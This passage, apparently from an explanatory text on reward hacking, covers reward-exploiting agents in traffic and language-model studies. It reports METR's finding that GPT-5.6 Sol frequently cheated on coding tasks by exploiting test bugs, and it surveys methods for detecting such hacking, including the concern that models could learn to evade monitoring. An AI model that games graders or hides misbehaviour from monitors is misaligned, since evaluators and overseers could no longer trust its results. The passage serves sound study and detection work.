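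Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of these the drop was abrupt. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned acceptable behaviour, but above a certain size the agent switched to a strategy that raised the average speed and made the average commute longer. This switch was hard to predict from the small networks' results. In most cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated.

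This more closely resembles the earlier constraint λx ≤ 0, where a tiny change in λ made a much better value available at once, than the jump in the workshop's plan when C's profit passes 2.75. A larger network can carry out strategies that a smaller one cannot, so its set of feasible choices has changed. Pan and colleagues describe the training reward as rising rapidly at the same point where the true reward drops. In the workshop, the two plans have equal calculated value at the breakpoint, so the forecast does not jump. A sudden rise in the training reward could be a useful warning, although a real breakthrough would look the same.

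The experiments compared separate network sizes, so they can't distinguish a true jump from a steep slope between two sizes. They also don't show that larger agents always exploit more. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward.

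### When a program does the grading

For programming tasks, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests and awards 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a model gets a 1 without solving the task, the grader has failed to check some condition. As with the workshop's missing oven, no number in the grader is wrong, so ranging has nothing to vary, and rerunning the grader would give the same undeserved 1.

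An evaluator can instead vary the rule for counting such successes. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, did this in June when trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the tests included over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

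METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
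| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval for the usual rule reflects the limited number of tasks but not the choice of rule, so it ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates. Counting cheating attempts as failures understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and counting them as successes measures the ability to get past the grader.

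All three treatments also rely on METR having found the cheating. Any attempt it missed counts as a success under every rule, so even the 11.3 hours could be too high. METR judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.)

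### Finding the exploits

A detector of reward hacking can miss an exploit or raise a false alarm, and false alarms can outnumber correct detections when exploits are rare. Suppose 1% of answers exploit the grader, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of honest answers. Only about 15% of the flagged answers would be exploits, so a developer who automatically punished every flagged answer would mostly punish honest ones.

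One kind of detector works like the rewording tests of reward models. Afrin and Shihab describe stress tests by Akter and colleagues (2026) that use controlled changes to separate gains in content from gains that depend on exploitable features. If adding a heading raises the score as much as correcting a mistake does, the reward is faulty. Such a test will miss any exploit that its changes don't affect, and it may raise a false alarm if a supposedly neutral change actually makes the answer better or worse.

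Other detectors use information from inside the model. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups answers by their gradients, the directions in which each answer would change the model's parameters. On one set of mathematics problems, the method reliably detected hacking from the earliest stages of training, before it became dominant. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number, dropped once more than 90% of answers were hacked, because the method tends to form groups of similar size. The drop alone does not show whether misses or false alarms increased.

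*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a simpler signal. It takes the difference between the model's average internal activity in hacked and honest answers, then measures how far a new answer lies in that direction. When this measure passes a threshold, the method adjusts the model's activity to make hacking less likely. The paper reports that these adjustments, derived from programming tasks, also reduced hacking in ordinary language tasks.

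Measuring how many exploits a detector misses requires knowing where the exploits are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that human inspection is too slow for large numbers of answers and that language models can be unreliable judges. It therefore builds known opportunities for cheating into text-based test environments, where a program can check whether a model has used them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in rewards based on written criteria to find the training step at which hacking begins. It also develops an automated agent that looks for this step in the training logs. Like the error planted in the workshop's record for C, both methods allow a fair test of a detector, but a detector that finds every planted exploit may still miss exploits that nobody anticipated.

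A drop in detections is also hard to interpret. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade the monitoring. The work on internal activity does not include tests on models trained to evade such detectors, which it leaves to future research.
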